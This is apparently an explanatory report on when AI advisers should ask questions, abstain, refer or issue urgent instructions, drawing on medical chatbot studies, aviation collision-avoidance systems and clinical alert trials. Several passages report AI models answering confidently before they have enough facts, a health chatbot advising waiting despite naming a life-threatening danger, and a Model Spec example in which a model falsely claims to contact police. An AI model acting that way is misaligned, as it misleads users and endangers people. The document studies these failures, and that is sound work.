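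Yang and Wu also compared the question Qwen picked with one drawn at random from the same list. Qwen gave a diagnosis in 68% of cases after its own question and in 57% after a random one. It gave a correct diagnosis in 44% and 38% of all cases, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. When it gave a diagnosis, it was right about equally often (65% and 67%). So choosing the question may have made Qwen give a diagnosis more often without making its diagnoses more reliable.

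The extra choices also did not clearly make Qwen safer. It made 105 correct and 32 wrong diagnoses when it could only "diagnose" or "abstain", compared with 78 correct and 30 wrong when all three actions were available. The third action prevented some errors, but it also replaced many correct diagnoses with referrals or requests that nobody could fulfil.

If every case without a diagnosis goes to a clinician, the three-action version avoids 2 wrong diagnoses but adds 29 referrals, which take up clinicians' time. Ignoring the burden of the questions, this is an improvement only if a wrong diagnosis is more than 14.5 times as bad as a referral. That ratio is at best a rough guide, because the difference of 2 could be due to chance.

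DDXPlus records the correct diagnosis for each patient but has no clinically validated label for whether a referral would have been right, so the study can't show whether GPT deferred too often or Gemini too rarely. A useful next step would be to have clinicians judge the same 200 situations, with the harm from delay and the cost of their time stated.

### Declining to answer and later advice

An adviser can also decline to answer without asking anything or referring the person elsewhere. This is called AI abstention, and it may affect how people treat later advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this in an experiment with preregistered hypotheses and exclusion rules. The 455 people in the final sample each made eight financial decisions, on matters such as credit cards and retirement savings. For each one,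 they chose an option, saw a message from an AI adviser, and could then change their choice.

One group's adviser withheld advice on two randomly chosen decisions in the middle of the session and displayed "No advice available" instead. The instructions said this adviser would give recommendations when its input was judged beneficial. The other group's adviser always gave a recommendation. On the last two decisions, both advisers recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen.

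Among the 115 participants who rated their financial skill highest, 38.2% accepted this later advice if the adviser had always answered, and 53.3% did if it had sometimes abstained. Among the other 340, acceptance was lower if the adviser had sometimes abstained (68.1% versus 73.4%), but this difference could be due to chance. The effect of abstaining differed between the two groups by a statistically significant amount.

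For the self-rated experts, abstention seems to have prevented a decline in how often they accepted advice when their first choice was poor. In these cases, experts with the constant adviser accepted its advice 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later, while those with the abstaining adviser accepted it 60.6% of the time early on and 67.2% later. The researchers think that constantly comparing the advice with their own judgement tired the experts. Experts with the abstaining adviser reported less mental burden (2.1 compared with 2.6 on a five-point scale), but in the researchers' analysis this accounted for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points.

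When one adviser abstained, the other recommended a different good option, even to people who had already chosen well. The experiment therefore partly compared silence with needless disagreement. The researchers found no sign that disagreement caused the experts' decline, but an adviser that confirmed good choices might also have kept their attention.

All the advice in the experiment was sound, so participants benefited from accepting more of it. With an adviser that is sometimes wrong, the same effect could increase over-reliance. The abstentions were also random, so participants could learn nothing from them about the decision they faced. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, by contrast, silence helps because people can infer from it that the program's evidence is mixed. A chatbot that abstains for any reason should also say who could answer instead.

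### Answering too soon and asking needless questions

An adviser answers too soon if a fact that could change its advice is still missing and worth asking for. Forethought saw this in current chatbots, and *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers experimental evidence for it. The study gave models 5,251 problems with up to four missing facts and let them ask for one fact at a time. In logic problems, the models almost always recognised that something was missing. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it, and they often stopped asking before they had enough information to determine the answer. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken.

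A model that answers too soon often asks one or two sensible questions first, then answers confidently. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives an example with a small Qwen model. Maria bakes 6 trays of 12 muffins, donates a quarter of them and sells the rest at $2 each, but the model has to discover these facts one by one. It asks two useful questions and then answers $144, which is the price of all 72 muffins. When the user mentions the donation, it corrects the answer to $108. If the user had said nothing more, the $144 would have looked like a careful answer.

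A model can also give the correct answer before it has enough information to support it. Huang and colleagues report that in an earlier medical test, a model with 30 billion parameters got roughly 60–70% of cases right from the opening information alone. Anyone reviewing transcripts should therefore check both whether the advice was right and whether the known facts were enough to support it. Models that asked questions in the wrong order were also less accurate, even when they eventually collected every fact. For example, a model should ask whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic before choosing an examination, because the answer determines which one should come next.

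A system can decide correctly when to ask and still give bad advice. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), trained Qwen models chose correctly between asking and answering about 94% of the time, but only about 35% of their final answers were right. If a transcript contains a good question, a clear reply and then bad advice, more questions are unlikely to help.

A question is unnecessary if no answer to it would change the advice. It may ask for something the user has already said, or for a detail that matters to the subject but not to this decision, such as the temperature of the people who were breathing normally. Such questions take time and can also reduce accuracy. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports that adding clarification that changed nothing about the task lowered accuracy by a further 4.43 percentage points on average, and the pattern appeared in all eight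 models.

Reviewers can replay a conversation to check whether the system asked a needless question or answered too soon. A question was needless if the advice stays the same when they replace the user's reply with each plausible alternative. An answer came too soon if adding any plausible version of the missing fact changes the advice. Reviewers should run each version several times, as in the test for gain and loss wording.

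User satisfaction is a poor substitute for such tests. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who answered clarifying questions felt better understood, were more satisfied and saw less need to double-check the response. But they rated its usefulness 5.6 out of 7, compared with 5.4 without questions, a difference that could be due to chance. If the questions haven't improved the advice, users who check it less may miss more of its errors.

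The burden a question places on the user is harder to measure than its benefit, and most of these methods assume a figure for it. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes a study that tests how much questioning people will tolerate. Participants describe a picture for an assistant to recreate and answer up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they like. They earn a bonus for a good match, so stopping early makes the bonus less likely. A designer could use the point at which people stop to estimate the burden of one more question, at least for low-stakes tasks like this one.

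## Setting the point at which urgent danger overrides the options

An override is a rule that makes a system stop presenting options and give an instruction. It is meant for dangers that leave no time for questions or a list of options. For example, if a user types that their father's face has dropped on one side and he can't lift his arm, he may be having a stroke. The chatbot should tell the user to call an ambulance, because setting out three courses of action with their drawbacks would delay help. Such a rule is hard to write because it must apply to the stroke but not to every headache.

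### Four conditions for an override

An override makes sense when four things are true:

1. Delay costs so much that no way of finding out more is worth the wait.
2. One action is best under almost any values the person might hold.
3. The signal of danger is reliable enough.
4. The person has no time to compare options.

In the infection example, testing first was no longer worthwhile for any patient once late treatment lost about 12.8 of the 20 points, and re-examining first was no longer worthwhile once it lost about 16.7. A rule meant for every patient needs the higher figure, because only then are both options ruled out. A system with a good estimate of one patient's probability of infection can override the options at a lower loss, as long as that probability is above the range where testing is worthwhile. An instruction to treat immediately can also include a test, as in "Take blood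 and start the drug now."

The second condition means that an average action threshold isn't good enough. Suppose some patients think the benefit of treatment is 4 times its harm and others think it is 10 times. Their thresholds are 20% and 9%. At a probability of 15%, an instruction to treat would be right for the second group and wrong for the first, so the system should show options until the probability passes 20%. The decision is much easier when a house smells of gas. Hardly anyone's values would change the advice to leave, because spending ten minutes outside does almost no harm. If the benefit is 1,000 times the harm, the threshold is about 0.1%.

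Whether a physician has time to compare the options depends on how fast the danger grows. At 3 points an hour, as in the earlier display, a patient at 25% loses only about 0.06 points on average while the physician spends five minutes comparing. At 3 points a minute, the patient would lose 3.75 points on average, more than the best option in that display was worth.

A system can still be useful when one of the conditions fails. For instance, an unreliable signal of a fast-moving danger may well justify a warning that prompts someone to check, even though it doesn't justify an instruction to treat.

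### How reliable the signal has to be

Suppose a danger is present in 1% of cases, and an alarm for it has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Among 10,000 cases, 100 involve the danger, and the alarm detects 90 of them. It also goes off in 5% of the other 9,900, which makes 495 false alarms. Only 90 of its 585 warnings, or about 15%, are correct.

If the benefit of acting is 4 times the harm, the action threshold is 20% and the alarm isn't reliable enough to justify an instruction. If the benefit is 10 times the harm, the threshold is 9% and the alarm is reliable enough. The table shows what happens if people act on every warning, with the harm of one needless action set at 1 point.

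| Alarm | Share of warnings that are right | Net points per 10,000 cases, benefit 4 | Net points per 10,000 cases, benefit 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 15% | −135 | +405 |
| Sensitivity raised to 100% | 17% | −95 | +505 |
| Specificity raised to 99% | 48% | +261 | +801 |
| Danger present in 5% of cases | 49% | +1,325 | +4,025 |

Catching every case of the danger barely raises the share of alarms that are true, because false alarms heavily outnumber true ones. Using the same alarm only where the danger is more common raises that share a great deal. A hospital could therefore let a sepsis alarm give instructions in intensive care but only warnings on an ordinary ward.

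In the independent check described earlier, the Epic sepsis model's alerts were right 12% of the time, so they would not meet the 20% threshold in the infection example. But 12% falls just inside the testing range when late treatment loses 6 points, so such an alert could reasonably prompt a blood test.

False alarms also lead people to ignore later alarms. In a 2006 review, Van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians dismissed between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those dismissals were probably right, but a physician who is used to dismissing useless warnings may also dismiss one that matters.

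This harm can outweigh an alarm's benefits even if the alarm passes the reliability test. The alarm in the first row, with a benefit of 10, gains at most 405 points. Suppose the same physicians already have a better alarm for another danger, and it is right 80 of the 100 times it goes off. Acting on all of its warnings would gain 80 × 10 − 20 = 780 points. If the new alarm's 495 false alarms reduce the share of these warnings that the physicians act on from 95% to 40%, the loss is 0.55 × 780 = 429 points, which is more than the new alarm gains.

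With f for the damage that each false alarm does to people's later attention, the threshold for an instruction becomes

Override threshold = (H + f) / (B + H + f)

Here f is 429/495, or about 0.87 points, which raises the threshold from 9.1% to 15.7%. The alarm is right 15.4% of the time, so it narrowly misses the threshold. A hospital could estimate f by checking how often clinicians act on its good alerts before and after it adds a new one. It could also remove the worst alerts. In *Towards The Automated, Empirical Filtering of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, Chazard, Boudry and colleagues (2021) study how to filter such alerts automatically using past patients' records.

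### How aircraft avoid collisions

Aviation has the best-developed override. Most airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and matters most in the last minute before a possible collision, when flight planning and air traffic control have failed to keep two aircraft apart. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that TCAS gives two kinds of warning. The first, a traffic alert, is descriptive advice that tells the pilots another aircraft is near and helps them spot it. If the danger grows, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which despite its name is an instruction, such as to descend at 1,500 feet a minute.

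TCAS compares several manoeuvres before it gives that instruction. It projects what would happen if the pilots climbed or descended after a delay of five seconds, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft. It then selects the mildest manoeuvre in that direction that leaves enough distance. For example, it won't instruct the pilots to descend at 2,500 feet a minute if 1,500 is enough. The pilots see only the chosen manoeuvre, because they have no time to study the alternatives.

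The rules in TCAS suited the air traffic of the 1990s. As traffic grew, TCAS produced many needless alerts, which engineers struggled to remove because changing one rule could affect the collision risk in unexpected ways. Its successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table computed in advance. For each situation, the table lists a penalty for every possible instruction and for giving none. A situation includes the difference in altitude, how fast each aircraft is climbing or descending, the time left and the previous instruction.

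The computation starts at the moment of collision and works backwards, like Foo and Chang's method for a sequence of medical tests. It assigns a very large penalty to a collision and a small one to giving an instruction or to strengthening or reversing an earlier one. In flight, the sensors can't determine the exact situation, so ACAS X averages each action's penalties over the likely situations and picks the action with the lowest average. It can choose among 16 advisories, according to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), and otherwise gives no advisory, to avoid distracting the pilot.

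Waiting is one of the options in the table, and sometimes it is the best one even when another aircraft is approaching at the same altitude. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the penalty is 10,000 points for a collision and 1 for an instruction. The other aircraft is equally likely to end up above or below. An instruction to descend now leaves a 0.01% chance of collision if that is the right direction and 0.2% if it is wrong, so the average penalty is 11.5 points, including 1 for the instruction. If waiting five seconds would show which way the other aircraft is going, and an instruction then would leave a 0.03% chance of collision, the average penalty is only 4 points. But if waiting another five seconds would raise that chance to 0.5%, the system has to give the instruction before then. Katz and colleagues describe the same pattern in a simplified version of the table.

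The same simplified table also has a region just before impact where neither climbing nor descending can prevent the collision. The best action there is to give no instruction, because an instruction would add a penalty without preventing the collision. This is correct only if the model is right that nothing can help.

Simulations suggest that TCAS reduces the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews respond. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that ACAS X reduces the risk further while giving fewer alerts. RTCA, a US standards body, accepted ACAS X as the next standard in September 2018.

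Any override also has limits on where it applies. TCAS gives no resolution advisories close to the ground, where there is little room to descend. In January 2025, a regional jet and an army helicopter collided at low altitude over Washington, D.C. The jet's pilots had received a traffic alert about 20 seconds before the collision, but no resolution advisory. Katz and colleagues note that TCAS worked as designed, and they think the accident shows the need for a version of ACAS X for helicopters.

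### The Überlingen collision

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were flying at the same altitude on crossing paths near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The air traffic controller, who was working alone, noticed the conflict less than a minute before the aircraft would meet and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided, and all 71 people on board died.

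Both instructions were reasonable, and either would probably have prevented the accident if it had been the only one. The aircraft would have missed each other if the Tupolev had descended while the Boeing stayed level, or if both crews had followed TCAS.

The two TCAS units had coordinated their advice. One unit picks a direction first and sends the other a message such as "Do Not Climb", so that the aircraft move apart. The controller wasn't part of that exchange. Katz and colleagues count the design of TCAS as a factor too, because its projections could be badly wrong when a crew's behavior didn't match the system's assumptions.

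Pilots' procedures now give TCAS resolution advisories priority over instructions from air traffic control. A controller who learns that an aircraft is responding to an advisory must stop giving it directions for avoiding other aircraft. This priority makes sense because TCAS updates its information about a close threat every second and coordinates both aircraft, while a controller has to notice the problem and speak to each crew by radio. The crews also needed to know the order of priority before the emergency, because they had no time to work it out once it began.

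A similar conflict could arise when someone uses a chatbot while on the phone with an emergency dispatcher. The dispatcher can ask questions and send help, so the chatbot should stop giving instructions and tell the person to follow the dispatcher's.

### Blocking a dangerous prescription

Hospital software can go further than giving an instruction by refusing to carry out an order. The antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole strengthens the effect of the anticoagulant warfarin, so a patient who takes both may bleed dangerously. In *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested a near-absolute block on prescribing the two together. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to work with or without the block, and counted how often a clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

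That happened in 111 of 194 cases (57.2%) with the block and 20 of 148 (13.5%) without it. The block changed what clinicians did, but the researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had received a treatment late, two the antibiotic and two warfarin.

The trial can't show whether the block did more good than harm. The block delayed treatment for four people and prevented the combination in roughly 85 more cases than expected without it. It prevented fewer than two serious bleeds if one in 50 of those cases would have led to one, but 17 if one in five would have. Nobody can set a sensible threshold without knowing how often the combination leads to a serious bleed.

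The block also fails the second condition for an override. Some patients need both drugs, and a physician can manage the risk with a lower dose of warfarin and frequent blood tests. A physician treating such a patient could have refused an instruction such as "Choose another antibiotic".

More recent alerts are gentler. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* describes a pilot trial in 2022 and 2023 of alerts for two newer anticoagulants, apixaban and rivaroxaban. The researchers randomized prescribers, and the alert appeared when someone ordered either drug against its label, for instance at the wrong dose for the patient's kidney function. Incomplete records caused false alerts in 16 of 243 cases (6.6%), and only one prescriber asked to leave the trial. The team also found and fixed errors in the alerts in two situations.

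A false-alert rate of 6.6% is far better than the 85% in the earlier example, but the two figures measure different things. The software can check a dose against a label almost perfectly, but that check doesn't establish whether the dose would have harmed the patient. The benefit in the threshold formula depends on that harm.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis alerts usually prompt staff to check a patient, so they resemble a traffic alert more than a resolution advisory. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent trial, which introduced an alert on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. The wards switched it on at different times, in random order, so the researchers could compare patients treated with and without it. The alert went off when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood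 pressure and confusion.

Among about 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert, after adjustment for other differences. Staff measured lactate, a sign of poor blood flow, more often and gave more fluids. But infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, which antibiotics can bring on, became more common. The alert probably saved lives overall. H is meant to include harms like these infections.

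Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a smaller trial in one emergency department, with 598 patients. When the software flagged a patient in the alert group, the physicians and a pharmacist saw the warning. These patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours under standard care, and spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next 28 days (a median of 24.1 against 22.5). The share of patients who got antibiotics did not differ between the groups, so the result matches Kshatri's call for earlier treatment without more overtreatment. The pharmacist's involvement may explain part of the benefit, since the alert reached a second person who could act on it.

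The two trials show that a simple warning can help when trained staff are close enough to check the patient, but a person at home with a chatbot has no such staff nearby. Neither trial compared a warning with an instruction.

### What AI developers tell their models to do

Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, the model should point users to emergency services or basic safety information when life is at risk, even if a company has restricted Claude to other subjects in its product. A chatbot for airline bookings should still tell a passenger with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance.

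OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) had a rule on preventing "imminent real-world harm" that neither users nor developers could switch off. The rule required models to step in when they identified a dangerous situation, but to avoid being "prescriptive about the solution" and to keep to common safety advice. In one example, a user reports a strong smell of gas, and the approved reply says they "might consider leaving the area immediately" and then contacting emergency services or the gas supplier. OpenAI marks a reply as a violation if it tells the user to open the windows and unplug the stove before running to a neighbour's home, and to try the gas valve in the basement if that fails.

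The rejected reply is bad advice because it gives the user two jobs to do in the house before leaving. But "might consider" is too weak for a situation that meets all four conditions. The reply to a user with a stranger outside their home is firmer, listing steps they "should take immediately", beginning with a call to emergency services. In that example, the violation is a reply stating that the model itself is contacting the police.

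The rule also covered live video. The model should stay silent when a user walks away from a lit stove, since a warning then counts as premature, but staying silent after dark smoke rises from the pan violates the rule. This applies the reliability test, because most unattended pans never catch fire and users would soon ignore a model that warned about each one.

When the user is working under scaffolding that looks ready to fall, the approved reply says it looks unsteady and adds "Please be careful," but doesn't tell the user to move. In a nearby example about a loose grip on a knife, OpenAI marks a reply as a violation because it gives a warning without direction. The scaffolding is the more urgent danger and calls for the clearer instruction, such as "Move away from the scaffolding now."

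The October 2026 revision of the Model Spec still has rules that users can't switch off. But according to Mowshowitz, its explanation of their purpose puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on protecting private information and obeying the law. He dislikes the change but finds most of the key elements still there. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* says that models should urge teenagers to contact emergency services or crisis resources when a risk is imminent.

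### Whether health chatbots send emergencies to hospital

A model may not follow its company's published rules. The 48% figure for ChatGPT Health mentioned earlier comes from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the service 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 conditions, and collected 960 responses. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls the study the first independent safety evaluation of the service, which OpenAI launched in January 2026.

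Three physicians had independently sorted the cases into non-urgent, semi-urgent, urgent and emergency. The service did well on semi-urgent and urgent cases, but its advice was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies and too urgent in 65% of non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

A scale with four levels has three thresholds. These results fit a service whose threshold for seeing a doctor was too low and whose threshold for going to hospital at once was too high, so it pushed people towards the middle levels. A single threshold set too high can't explain both errors. Middle-level advice is especially dangerous in an emergency, because an appointment in a day or two sounds responsible but may come too late.

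The service recognised classic emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but missed less obvious ones, including a dangerous complication of diabetes and the early stages of respiratory failure. DHInsights reports that in one of the respiratory cases, the service described the danger in its explanation but still advised the patient to wait. This agrees with the finding by Yamin and colleagues that much of the problem lay in the threshold for referral. A simple software check can therefore block advice to wait in any reply that names a life-threatening condition as likely.

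Playing down the symptoms made less urgent advice much more likely, with an odds ratio of 11.7 (epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026)). That would raise a 10% chance of less urgent advice to 57%, for example. People with real emergencies often play them down, or have a relative who does, so an override should depend on the symptoms and give little weight to anyone's reassurance. Messages about crisis help also appeared inconsistently when users mentioned suicidal thoughts.

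The cases were written descriptions, so they didn't test how well people describe their own symptoms. Bean and colleagues studied that in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised study with 1,298 people in Britain. On average, the models chose the right level of care in 56% of scenarios when they received the full description. People who used the same models chose it in less than 45%, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. The models, including GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may get more information from a conversation. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, argues that performance in real triage is what matters for such tools, and that human clinicians still do better there.

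### Setting, refusing and ending an override

Whoever sets the threshold should be affected by both missed emergencies and needless alarms, or at least hear from people who are. A chatbot company that is blamed for missed emergencies but unaffected by needless hospital visits will be tempted to set it too low. A hospital short of beds may set it too high. For ACAS X, the trade-off between safety and needless alerts had to suit regulators, manufacturers and pilots' associations. Engineers spent 15 months tuning the system, and ordinary airline pilots then tried it on real flights for nine months. Hospitals could involve nurses and patients in the same way. A chatbot's users have very different values, which is another reason to limit its overrides to cases where those values hardly matter.

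A person must also be able to refuse an urgent instruction. Pilots are expected to follow a resolution advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and a physician who knows that a patient needs both drugs should be able to proceed at once and give the reason afterwards. If each refusal leads to an audit, physicians will start to follow wrong instructions, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. Reviewing refusals in bulk is better. If most of them were right, the threshold is too low or the signal is poor. Aviation authorities can carry out a similar review because TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a report of every resolution advisory.

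Someone who refuses a chatbot's instruction may have a practical reason, such as the cost of an ambulance. The chatbot should do more than repeat the instruction. It can state the danger once more and then offer the next best course, for instance having a neighbour drive them to hospital now.

The advice should give the action first and the reason in the same sentence, as in "Call an ambulance now, because a drooping face and a weak arm can mean a stroke." This reason names facts the person can check, so if the chatbot has misread the message and the arm is weak from an old injury, the person can correct it in seconds. A probability would be harder to use at that moment, and the full explanation can wait until help is on the way. In an aircraft, the earlier traffic alert provides part of the reason, so the pilots usually know about the other aircraft before they have to move.

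The override should end when one of its conditions no longer holds. After a resolution advisory, the pilots return the aircraft to its original path themselves. For the patient with the possible infection, the instruction ends once the drug is started, and the physician then decides whether to continue it.

The threshold for continuing the drug is lower than the threshold for starting it. If a short course does an uninfected patient 1 point of harm and a full course does 5, continuing adds only 4, so it is worthwhile when the probability of infection is above 4/24, or about 17%, compared with 20% for starting a full course. A patient whose estimated probability slips from 21% to 18% should therefore stay on the drug. This gap also keeps the system from reversing its advice whenever the estimate changes slightly. ACAS X discourages such reversals by penalizing them directly. When the test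 result arrives, the display can show the options again. For a patient who started at 25%, a negative result lowers the probability to 4% and makes stopping the better choice, while a positive result raises it to 60%.

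## Testing whether instructions and descriptions lead to different decisions

A recommendation should influence people more than a fact or a risk score does, which helps when the advice is right and does harm when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this with clinicians, pilots and judges, usually by comparing descriptive advice with a recommendation. Depending on the field, they call the recommendation "prescriptive" advice, a "command" or an "advisory" display. Almost none of them tested urgent instructions like those TCAS gives, so applying the results to instructions is an extrapolation.

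### Flags and recommendations on a crisis line

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 online experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. Participants were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the man was white or African-American, and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim.

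About a fifth of the participants received no AI advice. The others saw the output of GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers had trained one version to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men, and another to suggest calling the police equally often for everyone. Some participants saw a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag for risk of violence when the model would have recommended the police, and no flag when it would have recommended medical help.

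The table shows the odds ratio for calling the police when the model's output pointed that way, compared with when it didn't.

| Form of advice | Model | Clinicians | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Biased | 2.82 | 3.82 |
| Recommendation | Unbiased | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Flag | Biased | 0.87 (no clear effect) | 0.99 (no clear effect) |
| Flag | Unbiased | 1.57 | 1.18 (no clear effect) |

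If a clinician would otherwise call the police in 30% of cases, an odds ratio of 2.82 raises that to about 55%, and one of 1.57 raises it to about 40%.

Participants without AI advice showed no clear bias. With biased recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. Non-experts showed similar gaps. Neither group showed a clear difference when given biased flags.

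But flags also weakened the influence of the unbiased model. Its recommendations nearly tripled non-experts' odds of calling the police, while its flags had no clear effect on their decisions. Clinicians still responded to its flags, though apparently less than to its recommendations. A hospital that switched from recommendations to flags to reduce the harm from a biased model would therefore also lose some of the benefit of an unbiased one.

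The experiment can't show which form led to better decisions overall, because the researchers measured agreement with the model and unequal treatment, not whether answers were right. The two forms also differed in more than wording, since a recommendation appeared for every call, while the alternative to a flag was a blank space, which is easier to overlook. The evidence that flags prevented unequal treatment is weaker than the evidence that people followed flags less than recommendations. For African-American men, the clinicians' odds ratio could plausibly lie between 1.06 and 2.25 with biased recommendations and between 0.76 and 1.65 with biased flags, and these ranges overlap a lot.

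It matters little here that GPT-2 is out of date, because participants saw only a one-line verdict. The larger change since 2021 is in people's experience of AI advice, which could affect how readily they follow it.

### Status and command displays in the cockpit

Sarter and Schroeder found a similar trade-off in 2001. They had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches each, some with ice forming on the wings or the tail. Wing icing and tail icing need different responses. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that identified the kind of icing, and nine had a command display that also recommended a response.

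Correct information from either display helped pilots handle the ice. Wrong information made them do worse than pilots with no aid, and it did the most harm when it came with a command or when the icing was of an unfamiliar kind. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, explain that these pilots erred mostly by following the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The groups had only nine pilots each, but Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) reported a similar pattern for command-and-control decisions, where accuracy fell most when a wrong aid recommended one specific decision.

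Manzey and colleagues expected to find the same thing and didn't. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. Some had no help when a fault occurred. The others had one of three aids:

- One diagnosed the fault.
- One diagnosed it and listed the actions to take.
- One did both, then carried out the actions if the student approved.

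The students tended to trust wrong diagnoses too readily whichever aid they had. One likely reason is that the diagnosis left little to decide. A student who believed a valve was leaking only had to order the matching repair. Descriptive advice can therefore mislead people as much as a recommendation does if only one action fits the description. For example, "This patient has sepsis" and "Chance of sepsis: 30%" are both descriptions, but the first puts much more pressure on a physician to give antibiotics.

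People may also follow wrong advice without checking it. In earlier experiments with the same life-support task, between 21% and 75% of participants acted on a wrong diagnosis, and most of them had not fully checked it against the system's readings. Checking does not always prevent the error, because people can look at readings that contradict the aid's diagnosis and either discount them or fail to take them in, as Manzey and colleagues found in a second experiment.

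*Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight* (Friesen, Borst and colleagues, 2022) compared a recommendation with something closer to option-based advice. In a simulator at Delft University of Technology, eight helicopter pilots flew around bad weather using three map displays. One was a plain map. The advisory display added the shortest safe route it could find with at most one turn. The third display shaded all the safe places to make that turn, with rings showing how many extra kilometres each would add, and the pilot chose among them.

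With each display, every pilot faced two abnormal situations that the software couldn't handle. In one, the shortest route passed through a gap between two areas of bad weather and needed two turns. In the other, a new area of bad weather appeared on the map, but the software didn't account for it when calculating routes. The pilots chose the best route in 6 of the 16 situations with the advisory display, compared with 14 of 16 with each of the other two displays.

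All eight pilots found the gap with the plain map, but only two did with the advisory display. When the new weather appeared, the suggested route ran straight through it, so pilots could see that the route was wrong. Half of them still went around the weather on the suggested side, which was longer.

Even so, the pilots preferred the advisory display, particularly when new weather had made its route useless. Some may never have noticed the gap, and so never learned how much shorter the route through it was. A designer who relied on pilots' ratings would have chosen the display that led to the worst decisions.

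The experiment was designed to test situations in which the advice was poor, so it can't show how often an advisory display would do harm in ordinary flying. The advisory display did help pilots judge their fuel. On the course without new weather, no pilot who used it wrongly expected the fuel to last for the rest of the course, while there were four such errors with the plain map and five with the display of turning points. Option-based advice may have the same drawbacks as the display of turning points, which preserved the pilots' judgement but led to no better routes than the plain map and was hard for some pilots to learn and use.

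### Trauma decisions against the clock

Recommendations seem to lead to better decisions in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The study tested 35 clinicians, including surgeons and emergency and critical care physicians, on 12 simulated cases of injured children. For each case, they heard a spoken report lasting about 90 seconds and had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or an intervention by a neurosurgeon.

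In three cases the clinicians had no AI support. In another three, a display collected the findings as they came in and highlighted abnormal ones. In the other six, when the report ended, the same display also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation for each decision. The researchers scripted the recommendations so that three in four were right.

Across 816 decisions, the odds of being correct were 1.80 times as high with information and a recommendation as with no AI support. With information alone they were 1.26 times as high, which could be due to chance. The odds were 1.44 times as high with the recommendation as with information alone, but this difference was not statistically significant (95% interval 0.96 to 2.14), so the recommendation may have added nothing or may have roughly doubled the odds.

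The timing of the answers is another reason for caution. In 134 of the 408 decisions meant to include a recommendation, the clinician answered and moved on before it appeared. Final answers chosen while the report was still playing were correct 64% of the time in the recommendation condition, compared with 55% with information alone and 56% with no AI. The recommendation can't have helped anyone choose those answers, because it hadn't appeared yet.

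Part of that gap comes from how the researchers sorted the answers. When a clinician corrected an early mistake after seeing the recommendation, they no longer counted the mistake among the early answers, which makes the remaining ones look better. But clinicians switched from a wrong answer to a right one after a correct recommendation in only 15 cases, too few to explain the whole gap. Chance may account for some of the rest.

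Mastrianni and colleagues also detected no difference in accuracy between decisions made with right recommendations and those made with wrong ones. Most clinicians had already made up their minds, and only two answers changed from right to wrong after a wrong recommendation. An emergency physician said that even a wrong recommendation "forces me to stop and think". A surgical resident worried that they would be more afraid to go against the AI in real life, where a junior physician may assume that it is right.

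### One recommendation or several options for sepsis

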